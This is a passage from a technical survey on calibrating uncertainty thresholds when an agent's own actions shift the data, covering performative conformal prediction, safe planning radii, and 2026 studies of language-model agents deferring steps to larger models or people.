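They prove convergence to a unique stable distribution when a change in the margins leads, through the other vehicles' reactions and the next calibration, to a smaller change in the margins. The safety guarantee applies only once the margins have converged.

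The simulations compared calibrating in four rounds of 250 encounters with calibrating once on 1,000. The target share of positions outside the margin was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| | Positions outside the margin | Runs that reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, single calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, four rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, four rounds with a retrained forecaster | 4.1% | 97.0% |
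| Three vehicles, single calibration | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, four rounds | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, four rounds with a retrained forecaster | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The single calibration gave margins so wide with two vehicles that some runs ended in deadlock, but with three vehicles, all using such margins, they were far too narrow. Designers therefore cannot assume that ignoring the shift will at least leave the margins wide enough to be safe.

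The intermediate rounds were less reliable than the final ones. With two vehicles and a fixed forecaster, the share of positions outside the margin rose from 0.2% in the first round to 16.6% in the second, and 6.5% of second-round runs had a collision. With three vehicles, the margins seemed to settle in the fourth round but then changed again. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable. They used smoothing weights of 0.8 and 0.9, which put most of the weight on the newest data, and the margins swung less at 0.2. A lower weight also reduces the overshoot from refitting in the two-state example.

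### A safety margin for each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a guard to this kind of loop so that a guarantee holds in every round. A car plans a route past a pedestrian and keeps clear of every path within a radius r of the predicted one. After repeated runs of the same plan, conformal prediction gives the radius q that those runs called for. But a new plan may change how the pedestrian walks. If that change is at most β times the change of plan, the next radius must satisfy

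next r ≥ q + β × (change of plan).

This is circular, because the planner needs the radius before it can compute the plan. To get around this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the plan changes by at most a constant times the change in radius. Let κ be that constant multiplied by β. The condition becomes

next r ≥ q + κ × |next r − r|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if the data require a smaller radius, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if they require a larger one. If the car starts with a radius of 2 meters, the data require 1 meter, and κ is 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 meters. One meter covers the errors already observed, and the other 0.33 covers the pedestrian's possible reaction to the new plan. If the data require 2.2 meters instead, the next radius is 2.4 meters. If κ is 1 or more, this formula cannot safely widen the radius, because each extra meter could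 cause a shift that takes at least another meter to cover.

With high probability over the collected runs, each new plan the planner can find meets the safety target. The proof that the radius converges needs a stricter condition, κ < 1/3. It also assumes that the designers know a safe initial radius and that everyone's motion responds smoothly.

The test simulated a pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car. Each plan lasted five steps, and the target was 90% safety. The radius and the route cost settled after a few rounds of 1,000 runs, and safety stayed at the target throughout. Because κ was sometimes above 1, the researchers estimated it locally and treated it as a tuning parameter, so the theorem did not cover the test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues added a quadcopter case study in the published version of 2026.

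### When feedback is too strong

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask whether any method could do better under strong feedback. They want prediction sets that reach their target coverage on the data produced by a performatively stable predictor. They measure feedback by the smallest L for which

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g)

holds for all predictors f and g, where TV is the total variation distance.

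If L is 1 or more, a method can guarantee the target coverage in every such environment only if its sets never exclude an answer. The proof uses two imaginary worlds, both with L = 1, in which someone publishes the probability θ of an event and people react to it. The event then happens with probability θ + ε in one world and θ − ε in the other, with both probabilities restricted to between ε and 1 − ε.

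Let ε be 0.001%. After a forecast of 50%, the event happens 50.001% of the time in one world and 49.999% in the other. Whichever forecasts the learner tries, 10,000 observations are too few to distinguish the two worlds reliably. But the only stable forecast is 99.999% in the first world and 0.001% in the second, so a useful prediction set must contain only "yes" in the first and only "no" in the second. A method that cannot distinguish the worlds must either include both answers or risk being almost always wrong. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because for any sample size, a small enough ε makes the worlds too similar to distinguish reliably.

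For L below 1, coverage is possible but takes more data. Suppose the event happens with probability a + Lθ in one world and a + δ + Lθ in the other. At any given forecast, the two differ by δ. The stable forecasts differ by δ/(1 − L), because each increase in the forecast raises the event's frequency, which raises the next forecast. At L = 0.9, a difference of one percentage point in the data becomes ten points at the stable forecast. Since statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the required data grow in proportion to

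1/(1 − L)².

This factor is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at 0.7 and 100 at 0.9.

Mahrous and Di Pietro reach the stable point by repeated retraining, then calibrate on fresh data from the final predictor. If that predictor is within a distance e of the stable one, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − α − Le. In simulations with L from 0 to 0.7, bringing excess misses below 2 percentage points took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases. This is about 200 cases without feedback (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5, an increase of only 2.6 times because about 97 cases are needed regardless of feedback. In a test with real credit records and simulated applicant behavior, coverage from calibration on the old data fell well below the 90% target as manipulation increased. Their method stayed close to the target but gave wider intervals.

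Plain refitting can be unsafe even when L is small. Near the stable rule in the two-state example, accepting one percentage point more of the off-track actions raises the off-track share by 0.16 points, so L is about 0.16. But that rise makes the next refit lower acceptance by 3.6 points. The sharper of the two retraining guarantees excludes such cases because its condition, Lβ/γ < 1, also limits how strongly the fitted predictor responds to the data.

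Strong feedback also doesn't rule out success in a particular environment, because the theorem concerns guarantees that must hold in all environments. In the two imaginary worlds, a higher forecast makes the event more frequent, which supports a still higher forecast. In the two-state example, however, refitting on data from a looser rule gives a tighter one. Opposing feedback like this can cause large swings, but smaller steps dampen them.

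### Mixtures of rules

Farina and Perdomo prove a convergence result that places no condition on how the data respond to the deployed model. It relies on no-regret learning, as does the guarantee for DAgger. In each of T rounds, the learner deploys a model, observes a case from the resulting distribution, and updates the model. Afterwards the learner draws a model at random from all those deployed. This mixture is stable in the sense that, on the data it produces, no single model's average loss is lower than the mixture's by more than regret/T.

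The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative θ′:

1. The observed case in each round is a fair draw from the current model's distribution. On average, the observed difference in loss between that model and θ′ therefore equals the true difference.
2. The no-regret property limits the sum of the observed differences to the regret, whatever the alternative.
3. The property holds even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the model, so it also holds when the model itself changes the data.

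For gradient descent on a convex loss, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead makes the predictions approach one half. Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ exceeds 1, meaning researchers know of no efficient general method and doubt that one exists.

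Using all past data has a similar effect on the choice between the loose and tight rules. With equal amounts of data from each round, the loose rule passes the refit only when off-track steps make up less than 2.8% of the pool. In the long run, it returns in about one round in 21. The accepted-error rate over all rounds is 1.7%, which meets the target, but it is still 10.5% in the rounds with the loose rule, so a stable mixture can include a rule that is unacceptable on its own.

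The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because it guarantees much less. In both imaginary worlds, always forecasting 50% is almost perfectly stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition. The best alternative forecast on the resulting data differs by only ε, which lowers the squared loss by ε², or one part in ten billion. But the event happens about half the time under the 50% forecast, so a prediction set with a single answer is wrong about half the time. The 50% forecast also gives almost no information about whether the exact stable forecast is near 0% or near 100%, and the coverage guarantee depends on which. Mahrous and Di Pietro make a related point about an earlier result by Perdomo, which is that probabilities can be correct on average within many groups without allowing a prediction set to exclude any answer.

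The method also needs many deployments, and each may require testing and approval. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo use newer tools from game theory to reach stable mixtures with fewer deployments.

### From single cases to whole tasks

Performative risk control, the L = 1 limit and the basic no-regret theorem all concern one-shot populations. Each loan applicant, for example, is a new draw from D(θ), and one applicant's outcome does not affect the next. Because steps within an agent's task do affect one another, the simplest way to apply these results is to treat a whole task as one case, as KnowNo does. D(θ) is then the distribution of complete tasks under the threshold θ.

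That means each case takes more work to collect. The 2,000 cases per round in the lending experiment would become 2,000 tasks, or 100,000 steps if each task has 50. Sensitivity also grows with the number of steps. If a looser threshold has an independent 1% chance of changing the action at each step, it changes at least one action in 39% of 50-step tasks. A small change per step can therefore produce a large L or γ for whole tasks.

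The two planning papers already work with complete runs, but they guarantee the accuracy of forecasts about other agents or the safety of a planned path, not the error rate of accepted actions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also fix the whole sequence of controls before the run starts, whereas a deferral rule decides at every step. Their smoothness assumption is plausible for a car that brakes slightly harder, but much less so for an agent on a website, where clicking one button instead of the one next to it can place an order.

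Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models. This would cover a case where the agent filled in a form wrongly under last month's threshold and the error still causes problems under the new one. But like the regret in Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model, the comparison covers only the data that occurred, not the states a different threshold would have led to.

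By the same reasoning as in KnowNo's proof, designers can avoid estimating the shift if any accepted error makes the whole task a failure and the helper always takes the single correct action. They can then evaluate a looser threshold on tasks recorded under the current one by checking the steps where the current rule deferred but the looser rule would have acted. If the agent's proposals match the helper's actions at all of these steps, the looser rule would have produced the same run. If any proposal differs, the task counts as a failure. The recorded tasks therefore give an unbiased estimate of the looser rule's failure rate, and the guard τ only has to cover departures from the assumptions, such as a helper's mistakes or an agent that behaves differently after a handover.

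This works in only one direction, because data from a loose rule do not show how a task would have continued if a tighter rule had stopped the first error. That is another reason to start with a cautious rule. The method also does not give the accepted-error rate per step, because that rate depends on what the agent does after its first mistake.

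## Deferral thresholds in language-model agents (2026)

Language-model agents often hand a step to a larger model and then take control back, so the larger model's actions affect the small model's later decisions. Piatrashyn and colleagues' published results for a household agent allow a rare check on how much this matters, because they include both the planned and actual numbers of handovers.

### Planned and actual handovers

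Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold using 100 runs of the small model alone, aiming for five handovers per run. They then switched deferral on for 400 runs in ALFWorld and 200 in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. For comparison, they tested a rule that handed over at random, with a probability per step of five divided by the average length of the calibration runs.

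The table gives the actual handovers per run under each rule.

| Small model and helper | Uncertainty score | Random |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 | 3.62 | 3.72 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-480B | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| ALFWorld: Llama3.3-70B, GPT-5.2 | 3.57 | 2.75 |
| ALFWorld: Llama3.3-70B, Qwen3-480B | 3.70 | 2.85 |
| MiniGrid: Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 | 3.49 | 4.46 |
| MiniGrid: Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-235B | 4.02 | 4.60 |
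| MiniGrid: Llama4-Maverick, GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 4.51 |
| MiniGrid: Llama4-Maverick, Qwen3-235B | 4.71 | 4.66 |

Two other uncertainty scores gave similar results, and the overall range was 2.9 to 3.7 in ALFWorld and 3.5 to 5.1 in MiniGrid. In ALFWorld this means 26% to 43% fewer handovers than planned, although Piatrashyn and colleagues call the discrepancy slight.

They attribute the shortfall to the large model, whose actions change the uncertainty scores at later steps. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the random rule ignores the scores and also fell short. Shorter runs are a likely second cause, since there are fewer steps at which to hand over if the large model helps finish a task sooner. This is also a policy-induced shift, because the deferral rule changes how often late steps occur.

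The token costs partly support this explanation. The small model proposes a command at every step, even when the large model acts, so its cost depends on run length. With random handovers, Qwen3-80B's cost in ALFWorld fell by 17% when GPT-5.2 was the helper and by 12% when Qwen3-480B was. If runs became shorter by the same percentages, five handovers would fall to about 4.2 and 4.4, well above the actual 3.72 and 2.85. At the planned probability of 21% per step, an average of 2.85 would require runs of only 14 steps, but each large model working alone took about 25. The published figures do not explain the rest of the gap.

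If both rules lead to runs of similar length, comparing the two columns removes most of the effect of run length. In this comparison, the score-based rule made between 22% fewer and 30% more handovers than the random rule, depending on the models and the environment, so no fixed correction to the threshold would fix the errors in both directions.

Chance may also have contributed. With one of the other scores, ALFWorld runs averaged 3.3 handovers, and the standard deviation was 5.3. If the calibration runs varied as much, 100 of them would determine the average only to within about one handover.

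Meeting the target of five would still not have limited the error rate. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge all 2,411 calibration steps, and it marked 856 (36%) as unhelpful. The plan was to hand over about 500 steps. Even if all of those had been unhelpful, the remaining 1,911 would have included 356 unhelpful steps, an accepted-error rate of 19%. Many of these errors, such as searching the same cupboard twice, only waste time. The researchers used the labels to compare uncertainty scores but reported none for the runs with deferral, so the accepted-error rate in those runs is unknown.

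### Handovers that come late

Deferral clearly helped the small model. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of tasks alone and 80.8% with score-based handovers to GPT-5.2, which completed 78.3% alone. The combined system cost about $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. But random handovers raised success to 77.0%, accounting for 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained. The remaining 3.8 points, which measure the value of choosing when to defer, are not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. In MiniGrid, success was 85.5% without handovers, 93.0% with random ones and 95.0% with score-based ones.

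The difference may be small partly because the score triggered many ALFWorld handovers late in a run. Prompts grow as the history gets longer, and the average score-based call to GPT-5.2 contained 36% more input text than the average random one. The small model grows more uncertain in failing runs, and selection probably also contributes to the late handovers. Piatrashyn and colleagues computed the handover rate at each step among the runs that reached that step. Successful runs end early, so the late steps come mostly from failing runs and hard tasks. The rate could therefore rise even if uncertainty stayed constant within each run.

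Either way, a late handover leaves the helper little time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports experiments in ALFWorld that show how much lost time can matter. The simulator's planner computes the remaining distance to the goal, so the researchers could identify the first action that took an agent farther away. In runs with such an error, it came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' stated confidence in that action averaged about 85%. The agents later made up the lost distance in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively, because they had used too much of the 50-step limit. These agents had no helper, so the figures do not show how many runs an early handover would have saved.

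### Recalibrating with deferral switched on

Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a warm-up period in which the agent runs with deferral active while software adjusts the threshold until the average number of handovers reaches the target. The idea is promising when the target is a number of handovers, because software can count them without anyone labeling actions. With a target of five, the software would lower the threshold slightly after a run with fewer handovers and raise it after a run with more. That would correct for both shorter runs and changed scores, however much each matters.

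Like ThriftyDAgger's request budget, a fixed count would not limit errors. If the designers froze the threshold after the warm-up, the count could drift again.

### Accepting or rejecting whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, set a threshold for complete runs instead of single steps. Their agents look up documents, call tools and then write an answer. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, based for example on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. The score for the run is

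S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 give a run score S of 0.40. The rule accepts the run if S ≤ λ and otherwise hands it over.

To choose λ, the designers collect n complete runs and have each one audited for failures at any step. They then pick the largest λ for which

(1 + number of accepted runs that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 8%, the threshold λ may accept at most seven failed runs. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it is accepted and fails is then at most α.

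As in KnowNo, the proof compares only complete runs with each other, so the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. Because the rule operates only after a run has finished, λ can affect whether the run is accepted but not what happens during it. One set of logs from the same agent is therefore enough to evaluate every possible λ.

Because the threshold does not affect the run, rejecting the run afterwards helps little if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. The method suits tasks where only the final output has consequences, or where someone can discard the agent's changes. The exchangeability assumption can also fail if one run affects the next, for instance through a shared database.

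### Intervening before the run ends

Opoku and Banahene also want to catch problems early, and their procedure lets the system stop, search again, switch to a safer tool or call a person during a run. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on what happens after the system takes one of these actions.

If the intervention ends the agent's part in the task, the guarantee still holds. The run score never falls as steps are added, because each new factor is at most 1. A run whose score has passed λ would therefore have been rejected at the end, so stopping it immediately gives the same decision.

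If the agent continues after the intervention, the calibration no longer describes what happens. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the rule would accept 60 finished runs, 5 of them faulty, and hand the other 40 to a person. The calibration counts those 40 as harmless. If the system instead makes the agent search again in these 40 cases, and the rule accepts 30 of the new attempts, 6 of them faulty, accepted failures rise from 5% to 11% of all tasks. The designers would have to collect new calibration runs with the interventions switched on. The proof also assumes that a lower λ never increases failures, but it might do so here by triggering more second attempts.

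The method's mid-run alarm has a separate guarantee, which limits false alarms. The alarm tracks a value that starts at 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by a factor that is larger when the step's loss is higher. The factors must average at most 1 as long as risk is acceptable, and the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often one checks. The guarantee does not ensure that the alarm will sound when something is wrong, since an alarm that never sounded would also satisfy it.

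### Tests under drift

When new runs differ from the calibration runs, the full method gives more weight to the calibration runs that look most similar to the new ones and becomes more cautious if few are similar. The weights measure similarity, not how much more often a run now occurs, so the exact guarantee for weighted conformal prediction does not apply. Opoku and Banahene prove a weaker bound that adds an allowance for the distance between the new runs and the weighted old ones.

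Tests of the method used streams of tasks in which searches, and often tools, became less reliable partway through. The table shows the share of tasks after the change in which the system accepted a faulty run, against a target of 8%.

| | Threshold on the final answer | Fixed threshold on whole runs | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated search and tools | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
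| Question answering with search | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live search and tool use | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Scoring the whole run produced most of the improvement in the first three tests. In the last test, a fixed threshold on whole runs fell far short of its target, so treating the run as one case does not protect against a change in the runs. The agent in this test searched real text passages and used a simple counting tool, but the researchers did not use a commercial language model.

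The full method met the target there by handing over 86.4% of tasks. By the paper's definition, the 5.5% is a share of all tasks, including those handed over, so about 40% of the 13.6% that the system accepted were faulty. A user who saw only accepted answers would find them unreliable.

The allowance for drift was too large to be informative. In a separate check, its median was 67.5 percentage points, compared with the 8% target. Opoku and Banahene present the allowance as a warning that the calibration data have become less relevant, which is a more realistic use.

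In all these tests the researchers imposed the drift from outside. Accepting or rejecting one run had no effect on later runs, so the results are little evidence about shifts that an agent's own actions cause.

### Handing over for good

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small model writes an answer piece by piece while software updates an estimate B of the probability that the finished answer will be correct. If B falls below a threshold, a large model takes over and completes the task without handing control back.

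Fitting the rule takes two stages. First, the designers run the small model alone on tasks with known answers and learn how signals such as its uncertainty about the next word relate to eventual success. They then compute the thresholds backward from the last step, using the cost κ of each further step, the cost γ of a handover, the cost L of a wrong answer and the large model's success rate q. At the last step, handing over is better if

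B ≤ q − γ/L.

With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, this threshold is 0.75. Earlier thresholds are lower if the penalty for waiting is small, because the next few words may show whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation, where each step added a penalty of 0.002, the earlier thresholds were 0.02 to 0.08 until the end. A simpler rule that left out the value of waiting started with a threshold of 0.83. Since the small model's initial chance of success was 60%, that rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step.

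Making handovers final removes one source of shift. The small model works alone until the handover, as it did in the runs used for fitting, and makes no decisions afterwards, so neither the threshold nor the large model can change the situations in which the rule uses B. The same would be true of Piatrashyn and colleagues' agent if the large model always finished the run, though that would mean paying for more of its steps. This holds only if new tasks resemble those used for fitting.

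Shaikh tested a simplified version, with one constant threshold, on 257 short Python problems. The small model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 62.3% alone, and the large one (7 billion) solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The two models together generated about as many tokens as the small model did alone, although the large model's tokens cost more.

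This test used cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, so the fitting and test problems came from the same collection. Shaikh did not test the rule on real tasks that differed from the fitting data. The closest test was a simulation in which some failing answers produced the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures with these signals rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%, so the agent asked for less help while making more mistakes, as in the two-state example.

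### Training on the agent's own states

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, measured how much it matters to train an agent on the states its own actions lead to. They taught two small student models to fix software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. At each turn of a training run, a random draw decided whether the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher's share of turns decreased over time. The teacher supplied the correct action at every turn, even when the student acted.

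The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports where software tests check each fix. The table gives the share of the 466 bugs that were fixed.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
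| DAgger with mixed runs | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student fixed about 20 more bugs when trained with DAgger than with plain imitation, and the larger student fixed about 30 more. The standard error of each difference is just under 3 percentage points if the results for the two training methods are treated as independent, so the evidence is stronger for the larger student.

The method in the third row of the table also trained on the student's own states but brought little improvement for the smaller model, which complicates the explanation. Li and colleagues argue that weak students fail early when they work alone, so their runs contain few useful later states. Runs get further when the teacher takes some of the turns. The two methods also used different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the states.

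A second measurement shows the shift more directly. The researchers let each trained 4-billion-parameter student work on 100 bugs and measured how far its word probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached (zero means perfect agreement). With plain imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as the student trained on more of the teacher's runs. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

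The training did not use a deferral threshold, but its records contain much of what one would need to fit one. They show the teacher's action in states that followed the student's mistakes, and one could also compute the student's confidence in those states. However, random draws determined the mixture that the states came from, and a rule that handed over at uncertain steps would produce a different mixture.

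### Pooled calibration and late steps

Averaging over all steps can hide the errors that matter most to a deferral rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* had Qwen2.5-32B estimate its chance of success after each step of 300 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and then fitted a single correction to the estimates from all steps.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Gap after correction |
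|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −7 points |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +1 point |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +26 points |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +41 points |

The correction reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but did not fix the overconfidence at late steps. Those steps hardly affect the average because few runs reach them. A threshold on the corrected estimates would look accurate overall and still let the agent continue in many runs that were about to fail.

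Fitting a separate correction for each step would help as long as the same kinds of runs kept reaching that step. A deferral rule changes which runs reach it, because the helper finishes some runs early and keeps others going that would have ended differently. The corrections would then need new data from runs with deferral switched on.

Two confidence signals from the same model can err in opposite directions. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 points over the last ten steps, but underestimated the chance that its next action was correct by 31 points. At late steps, a deferral rule based on estimated task success would hand over too rarely, while one based on estimated next-action correctness could hand over too often.

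### What remains unmeasured

Conformal methods for time series, such as adaptive conformal inference, adjust to data that change over time. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, nobody has yet studied how well these methods transfer to agents whose own actions cause the change. That claim is too broad if it includes agents that aren't language models. The guarantee for Lekeufack and colleagues' conformal controller covers losses caused by an agent's own actions, and Talli and colleagues tested an adaptive threshold in a simulation where each action affected the next state. Neither study tested a language-model agent on a multi-step task.

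The 2026 studies of language-model agents described here used benchmarks and simulations, so none isolates the effect in a deployed system. Opoku and Banahene name real deployments with human labels as the next step. Piatrashyn and colleagues compared planned and actual handovers on a benchmark, but not planned and actual errors.

Measuring the effect would take three sets of labeled actions: the original log used to fit the threshold, actions from the agent running with that threshold, and a new log collected over the same period as the agent's run, on similar tasks but under the old policy. Applying the threshold to the original and new logs would show how much the accepted-error rate had changed for outside reasons, such as a new website layout. Any difference in that rate between the new log and the running agent would be due to the agent's own actions and handovers.
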